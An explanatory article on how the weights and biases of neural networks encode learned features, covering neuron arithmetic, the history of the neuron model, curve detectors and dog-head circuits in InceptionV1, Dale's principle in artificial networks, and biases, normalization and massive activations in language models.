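# How weights and biases encode the features a neural network has learned

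## Neurons, parameters, activations and features

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object that the photograph could show. The network computes its output through multiplications and additions, from a few dozen to many billions of them, using adjustable numbers called weights and biases. Training sets these numbers from examples, and they stay fixed afterwards. Training changes nothing else in the network, so whatever it has learned about dogs' ears or French verbs must be in the weights and biases. Working out how they encode this knowledge is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

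### The neuron

The basic piece of a network is the neuron, or unit. It does two small calculations:

z = w·x + b

a = φ(z)

The list of numbers the neuron receives as inputs is x, made up of x₁ to xₙ, and w is its list of weights, one per input. The dot in w·x means that each input is multiplied by its own weight and the products are added up, giving w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The bias b is a constant added to this sum, whatever the values of x. The total, z, is the pre-activation. The activation function φ (phi) is a simple rule that converts z into the neuron's output, a, which is called its activation.

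A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1, and inputs 3 and 1, then z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the activation is 4. If the inputs are swapped, z = 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the activation is 0. The weight of 2 is excitatory because a positive input on that connection raises z, and the weight of −1 is inhibitory because a positive input there lowers z. This neuron fires, meaning that its activation rises above zero, only when the weighted inputs add up to more than 1. This threshold is always minus the bias for a ReLU neuron.

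A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the activation function, each layer would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. The layers between input and output are called "hidden". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the word for units whose correct values the task does not specify. The training examples specify the desired outputs, and the training procedure determines what the hidden units respond to.

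Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the sum of the squared differences. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight and bias moved slightly, shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

### Parameters and activations

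A network's weights and biases are its parameters, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are computed anew for each input. Despite this difference, people often speak of both as the place where a network "stores" what it has learned.

A small network from the 1986 paper illustrates the difference. It has six binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, which should turn on only when the inputs read the same forwards and backwards. Rumelhart and colleagues began with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and trained the network for 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible input patterns. One hidden unit ended up with weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, in input order. Weights at mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign.

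When the input is the symmetrical pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, one hidden unit receives 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, and its negative bias keeps it off. When the input is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the unit receives 14.2, which outweighs the bias, so it turns on and suppresses the output unit. The other hidden unit has the same pattern of weights with the signs reversed, so it turns on for the asymmetrical inputs that give the first unit a negative sum. Because the weights on each side of the middle are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, each of the eight possible half-patterns gives a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel.

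The activations changed between those two inputs, but the weights stayed the same. The network encodes "symmetrical" in how its weights relate to one another, not in any single weight. Someone who saw only the activations for one input could not tell that this relation existed.

The standard notation keeps the two kinds of number apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what evidence can support claims about the insides of language models, write the activations of layer l as

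a⁽ˡ⁾ = f_θ⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where θ (theta) stands for all the parameters and a⁽⁰⁾ is the input. Change the input, and every a may change while θ stays put. The two also allow different experiments, and Joshi and colleagues list them as separate targets for intervention. A researcher who overwrites an activation alters one run of the network. One who edits a weight alters the function itself, and with it the result for any later input that makes use of that weight.

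### Where the equation came from

The neuron equation descends from a model of the brain. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a nerve cell as a device that either fires or does not. The cell fired when the number of excitatory connections active at about the same moment reached a fixed threshold. A single active inhibitory connection prevented firing, however much excitation arrived. The structure of the net did not change over time, so training had nothing to adjust.

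McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion to show what such cells could do. A cold object that touches the skin briefly produces a feeling of heat, whereas longer contact feels only cold. In their net, a relay cell delays the signal from the cold receptor by one step and passes it to a further cell, which the cold receptor also inhibits directly. Continued cold keeps that cell from firing, but if the cold has stopped, the cell fires and its signal goes on to the neuron for the sensation of heat. The cell's firing thus amounts to the statement "there was cold a moment ago and now there is none". McCulloch and Pitts treated the response of any neuron as equivalent to a proposition about what had stimulated it, which is close to what researchers now mean when they say that a neuron represents a feature.

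In the same paper, McCulloch and Pitts also considered the softer kind of inhibition, in which each active inhibitory connection raises the threshold by one. They proved that for every net built on either this rule or the veto rule, some net built on the other gives the same results, though perhaps after a different delay. The softer rule can imitate a veto with enough inhibitory connections from the same cell. In today's terms, a veto is a negative weight large enough to outweigh all the other inputs. The theorem is about whole nets of on-off cells, so it does not mean that a single neuron of one kind can always replace a single neuron of the other.

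Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, used the graded version in a machine that learned. A unit in his design fires if the algebraic sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches its threshold, so inhibition subtracts from excitation and no longer cancels it outright. The machine learned a single "value" for each unit, which made all the unit's outgoing signals stronger or weaker together, so these values were not yet weights in the present sense. Rosenblatt also sided with those who thought that the brain keeps no copies of what it has sensed, and that experience survives only as connections that favour one response over another. The opposing school held that the brain stores coded copies, so that anyone who knew the code could reconstruct the original scenes from the wiring.

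The modern form was in place by 1986. In the networks of Rumelhart and colleagues, each connection has its own weight, positive or negative, and training adjusts every weight. The threshold also becomes a weight. Each unit gets an extra input that is always 1, and the weight on that input, called the bias, equals the threshold with its sign reversed.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the recent research on features concerns language models, and nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and from then on it keeps one running vector for every position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. The model passes it through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Every layer calculates something from the stream as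 it stands and adds the result back in. An undated set of online notes, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, writes the MLP step as

x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})

where m is the MLP layer and x the stream, and the attention step has the same form. After the last block, a final set of weights converts the stream into a score for each token that could come next.

Attention layers move information between positions. By the time the model reaches the word "she", an attention layer may have copied information about "Marie" from ten words back. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do not move information between positions. Arora (2022) points out in *Some intuitions about transformers* that they still use context, because the stream at each position already contains what earlier attention layers have brought there. MLP layers also do most of the arithmetic. Arora puts their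 share at 80% in OPT-175B, a language model Meta released in 2022.

An MLP layer consists of neurons like the one above. For each of them x is the residual stream at one position, and w is the neuron's list of input weights, one for every entry in the stream. The neuron has a second list too, its output weights. The layer multiplies this list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the stream. The input weights thus settle when the neuron fires, and the output weights settle what its firing does to everything downstream. (Many current models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through an activation function.)

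Despite their name, "attention weights" are activations, not parameters. They determine how much an attention layer takes from each earlier position, and the model calculates them again for each text. The layer's parameters are the fixed matrices it uses to calculate them.

### What "feature" means

Joshi and colleagues list several meanings of the word "feature". In early work, a feature was often a single neuron. Under the linear representation hypothesis, it is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' activations that varies with some property of the input. They report that the word now most commonly refers to a dictionary element of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to re-express a layer's activations as a combination of many parts, few of them active at once. Each part is a dictionary element, one basis direction in the encoding that the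 autoencoder has learned. In work on circuits, a feature may be any node in the diagram of a computation. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the network's representation, and leave it to experiment whether that subspace means anything to a person.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a study of why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, start from the other end. For them a feature is a pattern in the input data, such as curvature or the colour yellow, which some layer of the network encodes as a direction. They write a layer's activations as

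a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

Each φᵢ is a feature vector, the direction for one feature (unrelated to the activation function φ). Each fᵢ(x) is a single number that measures how strongly that feature is present in the input x.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the feature vector for "yellow" is (0.6, 0.8). An input in which yellow has strength 5 adds 3 to the first neuron's activation and 4 to the second's. If a neuron in the next layer has 0.6 and 0.8 as its weights, it receives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is exactly the strength of yellow because no other feature is present. A feature represented by a single neuron is a special case whose vector has only one nonzero entry, such as (1, 0).

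From here on, "feature" has roughly this second sense: a property of the input that the network represents, by one neuron or by a direction across many. Separating the property from whatever represents it lets us ask whether each neuron stands for one feature. A dictionary element is then a candidate for a feature, and may be a poor one. As Joshi and colleagues note, a sparse autoencoder finds a set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but other sets might do so too. The definition also assumes that networks represent properties along directions, which Masip and colleagues call a working assumption. It could fail for some properties.

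Rumelhart and colleagues gave an early example of features in single units. They trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, until it could answer questions such as who Colin's aunts are. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people and contained nothing about their ages or nationalities. Yet when the researchers drew the weights from those inputs to six hidden units, they saw that one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network was trained on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and got the other four right.

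To say that a network "has" a feature can mean at least four things, and each needs its own word. With "yellow" as the example:

- Decodable: someone can work out from the activations whether the input is yellow.
- Encoded: the parameters compute yellowness, so that some neuron or direction varies with it.
- Active: the yellow feature is firing on this particular input.
- Used: later parts of the network act on the yellow feature, so that changing it changes what they do.

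## How positive and negative weights pick out a pattern

For a single neuron to encode a feature, its weighted sum w·x must be high for inputs that contain the feature and low for inputs that lack it. One way to understand the sum is to treat the weights as a template. The sum is larger when the input resembles the template, but also when the input is stronger.

### The weighted sum as a comparison

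A standard identity separates these two influences:

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

Here |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors, each the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. The symbol θ now means the angle between the vectors, not the network's parameters. The cosine is 1 when the input is a positive multiple of the weights, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when the input is a negative multiple of the weights.

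Training fixes |w|, so only |x| and cos θ change from one input to the next. A large sum can mean that the input matches the template well, or that it matches poorly but |x| is very large.

A neuron might have three neighbouring pixels as inputs, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The table gives its weighted sum for two possible sets of weights.

| Input | Pixels | Weights (−1, 2, −1) | Weights (0, 2, 0) |
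|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bar | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Edge | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform light | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Both neurons have an excitatory weight of 2 on the middle pixel. The neuron with weights (0, 2, 0) responds equally to anything with a bright middle. The neuron with weights (−1, 2, −1) responds most strongly to a narrow bar, but only because its inhibitory weights subtract 1 from the sum for each bright neighbour.

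The weights (0, 2, 0) give the same weighted sum for all three inputs, even though the cosine falls from 1 for the bar to 0.71 for the edge and 0.58 for uniform light. The input's length grows from 1 to 1.41 to 1.73, which exactly cancels the fall in cosine. For the weights (−1, 2, −1), the cosine falls from 0.82 to 0.29 to 0, much faster than the length grows, so the weighted sum falls too.

Even with inhibition, the neuron's sum still depends partly on the strength of the input. An edge five times as bright, (0, 5, 5), gives the neuron with weights (−1, 2, −1) a sum of 5, which is more than the original bar gave. A faint bar on a bright background, (3, 4, 3), gives 8 − 6 = 2, the same as the bar on a dark background, although its cosine with the weights is only 0.14. The weights add up to zero, so light that falls equally on all three pixels has no effect. A bias can suppress the weaker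 responses by raising the threshold. Working out what a neuron detects therefore requires knowing both its weights and the inputs it actually receives.

### Curve detectors

The same logic holds in large networks. Researchers have traced it in most detail in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron has a copy at each position, and each copy receives input only from a small patch around it.

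In the first layer the inputs are pixels, so a plot of a neuron's weights is a picture of its template. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) that many of these pictures show the same few patterns, rotated, resized or in different colours. In later layers the inputs are the activations of earlier neurons, so a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.5 from neuron 212 without knowing what neuron 212 responds to.

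Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that once the earlier neurons are understood, the weights connecting them to later neurons can be read too. Their main example was a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, it is not unusual to find a dozen neurons that detect one feature in different orientations or colours.

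The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight for every relative position. When the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid lie along a curve of that orientation, with small negative or zero weights around them. The earlier detector therefore excites the later neuron wherever it detects a piece of the curve along the path the full curve should follow.

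When the two neurons prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. An arch and a bowl share a nearly flat stretch, so a neuron with only positive weights would respond partly to both, much as a neuron with weights (0, 2, 0) responds to both the bar and the edge. With the negative weights, evidence for a bowl reduces the arch neuron's response.

Olah and colleagues took four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart and laid out the weights between every earlier and later pair. Each later detector was excited by the earlier one of the same orientation and inhibited by the opposite one, and the grid of weights rotated by the same amount as the curve. They chose these four because their weights were clean and their spacing even, so the other detectors in the family are presumably less tidy. The grids are also simplified, because the researchers multiplied together the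 two sets of weights between these layers and ignored the ReLU that separates them.

A neuron can be inhibited more by features similar to the one it detects than by very different ones. InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that detect a spot of one hue surrounded by another. In the circuit that Olah and colleagues show, earlier neurons that detect the same hue excite each of these neurons, while those that detect a slightly different hue inhibit it. The weights for very different hues are close to zero. Very different hues do inhibit in the earliest layers, but by the later layers the network has already separated them, so the inhibition comes mainly from similar hues.

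### Testing whether they detect curves

A plausible pattern of weights might still be misleading, so Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves, only three of which depend on the weights. The first of the seven is that starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible reliably produces pictures of curves. Everything in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so this shows that curves cause the neuron to fire, not just that the two are correlated. It is weaker evidence of what the neuron does with ordinary photographs.

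The team then examined how one of the ten neurons responded to ordinary photographs. It fired in about 11% of cases, and its average pre-activation was around −200. The strongest activations came from good curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines mostly gave values near zero. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, as expected if opposing curve detectors inhibit the neuron.

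One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The labels corresponded well to the strength of the activation. However, strong activations are very rare, and the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the images that would count as curves. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, because many images contain faint curves that are easy to miss or imagine. When they weighted each image by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its output. The rest would have to be explained as noise or mislabelled images.

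Drawn curves gave a cleaner test because the researchers could set the orientation and radius exactly. The best drawings pushed the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. Angles excited the neurons less than curves did, and rounding off the corner made the response stronger. The drawings also revealed a weakness in the neurons, whose activation sometimes moved by several standard deviations after barely visible changes in orientation or curvature. A template comparison alone would produce a smoothly changing response, but these neurons come after several layers, which can amplify small changes in the image.

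As an image rotates, one detector gradually stops firing and its neighbour starts, as expected if the neurons are rotated copies of one detector. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described the family as covering the full 360 degrees, but later measurements showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two quite different orientations cover some of the missing orientations.

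The most demanding test was to build curve detectors by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights themselves, without training, using what they had learned from InceptionV1. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the work as a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The hand-built circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, though they handled varied colours and textures less well.

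I think this is the best evidence about the weights, because a network based on a wrong account of the algorithm would probably not have worked.

The experiment does not show whether InceptionV1's own detectors do anything else. They also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain, and the tests do not rule out a rare second kind of image that makes them fire.

### Curves that no single neuron detects

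*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) offers a further explanation for the gaps in the curve family. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. In mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons. Some of these features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves in orientations that no neuron covered. The network already represented these curves as directions across several neurons.

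Gorton also looked at one of the neurons that respond to two orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature grew weaker and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This fits the suspicion, but the penalty also influences how an autoencoder divides activity into features, so the trend doesn't prove that the network treats the two curves separately.

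Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents selected examples rather than a systematic survey. The autoencoder for mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's branches, the one with 5 × 5 grids of weights, where most curve detectors are. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, no feature had more than about 80% of its positive weight in that branch.

### Dog heads

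In later layers of InceptionV1, inhibition also helps distinguish between alternatives. ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of the network's neurons are devoted to them. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. At each step the two inhibit each other. Their outputs then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

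A simplified version shows what the mutual inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let every weight be 1 or −1:

left = ReLU(L − R)

right = ReLU(R − L)

head = left + right

If L is 3 and R is 1, the left neuron gives 2, the right neuron gives 0, and the head neuron gives 2. If L and R are both 3, they cancel and the head neuron gives 0. A neuron that just added L and R would give 4 in the first case and 6 in the second, so it would respond more to a jumble of dog parts than to a proper head. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

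The real circuit is less strict than this, because parts of heads also influence the later neurons by more direct routes. But its weights still depend on position. Neurons for a head with a neck receive excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the neurons that merge the two pathways, the area of excitation extends in a different direction for each pathway, so that the snouts meet at one point. InceptionV1 also has a mirrored pair of neurons for a person beside an animal. Olah and colleagues show that human detectors excite each of these neurons on the side where the person belongs and inhibit it on the other.

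A much simpler neuron, which adds up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear, could have been enough. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent found the more complex solution. Their evidence for this circuit is weaker than their evidence for the curve detectors. In *Zoom In*, they planned to test the circuit by editing its weights but had not yet done so. Olah reported in the talk that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. This suggests that later layers use the detector, but the slides give no numbers and no comparison with animals that faced left.

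### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The words "excitatory" and "inhibitory", borrowed from neuroscience, fit artificial neurons only loosely. If a weight is −2 and its input is −3, the product is 6, so the "inhibitory" connection excites the neuron. This cannot happen between layers of InceptionV1 that are separated by a ReLU, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. It is common in transformers, where the entries of the residual stream can have either sign. The weights can still be read as a template there, with a negative weight matching a negative input.

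Artificial neurons also differ from most biological ones in that they can excite some neurons and inhibit others. For example, an early curve detector in InceptionV1 excites later detectors of its own orientation and inhibits those of the opposite one. Under Dale's principle, a biological neuron releases the same set of neurotransmitters at all its output terminals, so in a network model its outgoing weights are all positive or all negative. Li, Cornford and colleagues note in *Learning better with Dale's Law* that neurons in rare cases release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters.

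An excitatory neuron can still have an inhibitory effect if it excites an inhibitory neuron that acts on the target. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, used this idea to design networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, which they called Dale's ANNs, or DANNs. Each layer replaces the usual weight matrix W with three matrices that contain no negative numbers:

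W = W_EE − W_EI W_IE

W_EE holds the direct connections between excitatory units. W_IE carries signals from excitatory units to inhibitory ones, and W_EI carries the inhibition to the excitatory units of the next layer. If the direct connection between two excitatory units has a weight of 1 and the route through the inhibitory units subtracts 3, the effective weight is 1 − 3 = −2. The effective weight between any pair of excitatory units can therefore be positive or negative, even though each unit's own outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory.

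Earlier attempts had usually made networks learn worse, but Cornford and colleagues report that their networks learned as well as standard ones. To achieve this, they chose starting values so that inhibition balanced and rescaled the excitation, and corrected the size of the updates to the inhibitory units' parameters.

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested the obvious explanation for the earlier failures, that fixed signs leave a network with fewer possible solutions. They used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activations back in as input. They compared standard networks, DANNs, and a simpler design that only makes each unit either excitatory or inhibitory. The simpler design did worst on all four tasks, which included classifying handwritten digits and predicting the next word in newspaper text. DANNs performed about as well as the standard networks.

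On the digits, the simpler design's error was about 2.3 percentage points higher than the standard network's. Fixing the signs of a standard network's weights raised its error by only about 0.7 points, while giving it the simpler design's singular values at the start of training raised it by about 1.5. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its input in different directions.) Li and colleagues conclude that badly distributed starting weights increased the error more than the signs did. *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks* reports consistent results from spiking and non-spiking models, in which networks that obeyed Dale's principle closely approximated the computations of networks that did not, and were less affected by noise in their connections.

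Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, let training decide which units should be excitatory and which inhibitory. Their network matched an unconstrained one on a set of 20 tasks that involve memory, decisions and switching between rules. It also beat the earlier designs, including DANNs. This seems to conflict with the finding that DANNs do as well as standard networks, but the results may depend on the tasks and training settings. The main comparison used a single learning rate (the size of each training step), though they also tried others and found that their network trained stably over a wider range than most.

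They then trained it on the simpler task of picking the stronger of two noisy signals. The units formed two groups, one for each answer, with mostly excitatory weights within each group and mostly inhibitory weights between them, much like the left-facing and right-facing pathways for dog heads. In an unconstrained network trained on the same task, the weights within groups did not clearly differ from those between groups.

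## How biases set the threshold for firing

A ReLU neuron fires when its weighted sum exceeds its threshold, which is minus its bias:

w·x > −b

The input vectors x for which w·x equals −b form the boundary between firing and not firing. If x has two components, the boundary is a straight line, and if it has three, the boundary is a plane. With more components, it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

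The identity w·x = |w| |x| cos θ shows where the boundary lies. Dividing both sides of the inequality by |w| gives

|x| cos θ > −b/|w|

The left side is how far the input extends in the direction of the weights. The boundary is therefore perpendicular to the weights, at a signed distance of −b/|w| from the origin, the point where every input is zero. Changing the bias slides the boundary without tilting it. If the bias is positive, the origin is on the firing side, so the neuron fires even when it receives no input. Doubling the weights and the bias together leaves the boundary in place and doubles the activation. A bias of −3 therefore sets a higher threshold for a neuron with small weights than for one with large weights.

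### One set of weights, two functions

The bias alone can change which function a neuron computes. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1) and two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The table gives its pre-activation for two possible biases.

| Inputs | Weighted sum | Bias −0.5 | Bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 (off) | −1.5 (off) |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 (fires) | −0.5 (off) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 (fires) | 0.5 (fires) |

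With a bias of −0.5, the neuron computes OR, because one active input is enough to make it fire. With a bias of −1.5, it computes AND, because it needs both inputs to be active. A bias of 0.5 would make it fire for every input, and with a bias of −2 it would never fire.

No bias would make this neuron compute XOR. It would have to fire when the sum is 1 and stay off when the sum is 2, but a sum of 2 exceeds any threshold that a sum of 1 exceeds.

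### Misses and false alarms

The three-pixel neuron with weights (−1, 2, −1) has a weighted sum of 2 for a bright bar, 1 for an edge and 0 for uniform light. A bias of −1.5 makes it fire only for the bar, with an activation of 0.5. But a bar at half brightness, (0, 0.5, 0), gives a sum of 1 and a pre-activation of −0.5, so the neuron doesn't fire. The dim bar has the same sum as the full-strength edge, so any bias that makes the neuron fire for the dim bar also makes it fire for the edge.

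More generally, a bar of brightness s gives a sum of 2s, and an edge of brightness s gives a sum of s. The table shows how bright each must be for the neuron to fire.

| Bias | Bar must be brighter than | Edge must be brighter than |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A more negative bias causes fewer false alarms from edges but more missed bars. The best bias depends on how often dim bars and bright edges occur and how much each kind of mistake adds to the loss.

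Changing the weights can separate the two patterns better. With weights (−2, 2, −2), an edge gives a sum of 0 however bright it is, so a neuron with zero bias fires for every bar on a dark background and for no edge. But it misses a faint bar on a bright background. The input (3, 4, 3), which gave a sum of 2 with the old weights, now gives 8 − 12 = −4.

### Smooth thresholds

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, but many activation functions change gradually. One of the oldest is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides (Kanari, 2025), describes the bias as sliding this curve sideways. The neuron's output rises gradually through 0.5 at the threshold.

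Transformers often use GELU or SiLU, which are closer to ReLU. SiLU is z multiplied by σ(z). GELU is z multiplied by the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution is below z. The table shows each function's output for the three-pixel neuron with a bias of −1.5.

| Input | Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
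| Half-brightness bar, or edge | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uniform light | −1.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.27 |

With GELU or SiLU, the output still crosses zero where w·x = −b, but it is slightly negative just below that point. The neuron still passes on some information about the dim bar, which ReLU would have erased. A negative activation also reverses the effect of the neuron's output weights. This reversed effect is limited because GELU never falls below about −0.17 or SiLU below about −0.28, and both return towards zero when z is very negative.

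With these functions, the size of the weights and bias determines how sharp the threshold is. If all of them were ten times larger, the bright bar would give a SiLU output of 4.97 and the dim bar −0.03, which is almost what ReLU would give.

### Models without bias terms

Many recent language models have no bias terms in most of their layers. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, did have them. *GPT Architecture Evolution* gives the formula for its MLP layer as

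GELU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where b₁ holds one bias for each neuron. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the layers of Meta's Llama models with no such terms in either attention or MLP layers. They add that Llama's design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

Newer open models differ in whether they use biases. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which split an MLP layer into smaller networks called experts and use a router to choose a few experts for each token. *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a programmer's blog post, lists no biases for the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an exception, with biases in its attention layers, experts and router. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows that biases are off by default in DeepSeek-V4's attention and MLP layers. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4*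 lists a bias in the model's router, but this bias is meant to spread work evenly among the experts, so it doesn't set any neuron's threshold.

Without a bias, −b/|w| is zero and a neuron's boundary passes through the origin. The neuron can still have a useful threshold if part of its input never changes. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a model without biases can always simulate one with them if it has an extra dimension that is always 1. Rumelhart and colleagues used the same trick to turn thresholds into weights.

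A weight on any input that stays roughly constant can act as a bias, even if that input isn't 1. Suppose the three-pixel neuron has no bias but has a fourth input that is always about 5. A weight of −0.3 on this input contributes about −1.5, which restores the old threshold. If the fourth input varies between 4 and 6, the threshold varies between 1.2 and 1.8.

Normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer, can supply a constant. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which standardizes the vector's entries, multiplies each by a learned scale, and adds a learned constant. If β is the list of these constants, a neuron that takes the result as input always receives w·β, which works exactly like a bias. Online notes from the Bau Lab describe how to fold such parameters into the next layer's weights. Llama uses RMSNorm, which has a learned scale but no β. Dividing a vector by its length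 can't change the sign of w·x, so RMSNorm alone can't move a neuron's threshold away from zero.

The residual stream may also contain a nearly constant component of its own. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found one while looking for ways to train models with only four bits per number, as they report in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. In the inputs to the deepest MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, almost all the tokens' vectors pointed partly in the direction of their average. Along another direction they checked, some vectors pointed one way and some the other. The shared component generally grew during training.

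If x̄ is the average input, a neuron's weighted sum splits into two parts:

w·x = w·x̄ + w·(x − x̄)

The first part is the same for every token, so it acts as a bias, and the second is specific to this token. Cao and colleagues make the same split for the whole layer so that they can store the two parts separately. They calculate the average for each batch of text, so the first part works as a true bias only if the average stays about the same across batches.

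An experiment in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) suggests that a lack of biases is not the only reason models learn such constants. The model learned an average state that, when converted into token scores, favoured common tokens such as commas and "the". When the researchers added a learned bias to this conversion, the bias favoured the same tokens, but the length of the average state fell by only 6%. The paper suggests that the average also has another role, perhaps keeping the size of the state steady for RMSNorm, which a bias at the output could not do.

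### Massive activations

Some of the constants in language models are very large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. LLaMA2-7B has at most four, always in the same two dimensions of the vector and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. The largest is about 2,000, while the median size of an entry is about 0.2. These large entries appear abruptly after the second layer and hardly change until the last few layers.

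The researchers tested what these values do by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five sets of test questions from 68.95% to 36.75% and ruined its predictions of ordinary text. Setting the same number of typical activations to zero did no harm. When the researchers replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 68.94%. The massive activations therefore act like biases, since the model needs them but works as well when they don't vary with the input.

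Only attention can carry the effect of massive activations to other positions. Later positions direct most of their attention to the tokens with massive activations. The output of an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer) can then be split into two sums:

Σ_{i in C} pᵢvᵢ + Σ_{i not in C} pᵢvᵢ

C is the set of tokens with massive activations, pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i, and vᵢ is the vector that the head copies from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the first sum is nearly the same at every position and across texts, so the head in effect adds a constant vector to the stream. Neurons in later layers could use this constant to set their thresholds, though the interventions do not show how much of the damage came from changes to those thresholds.

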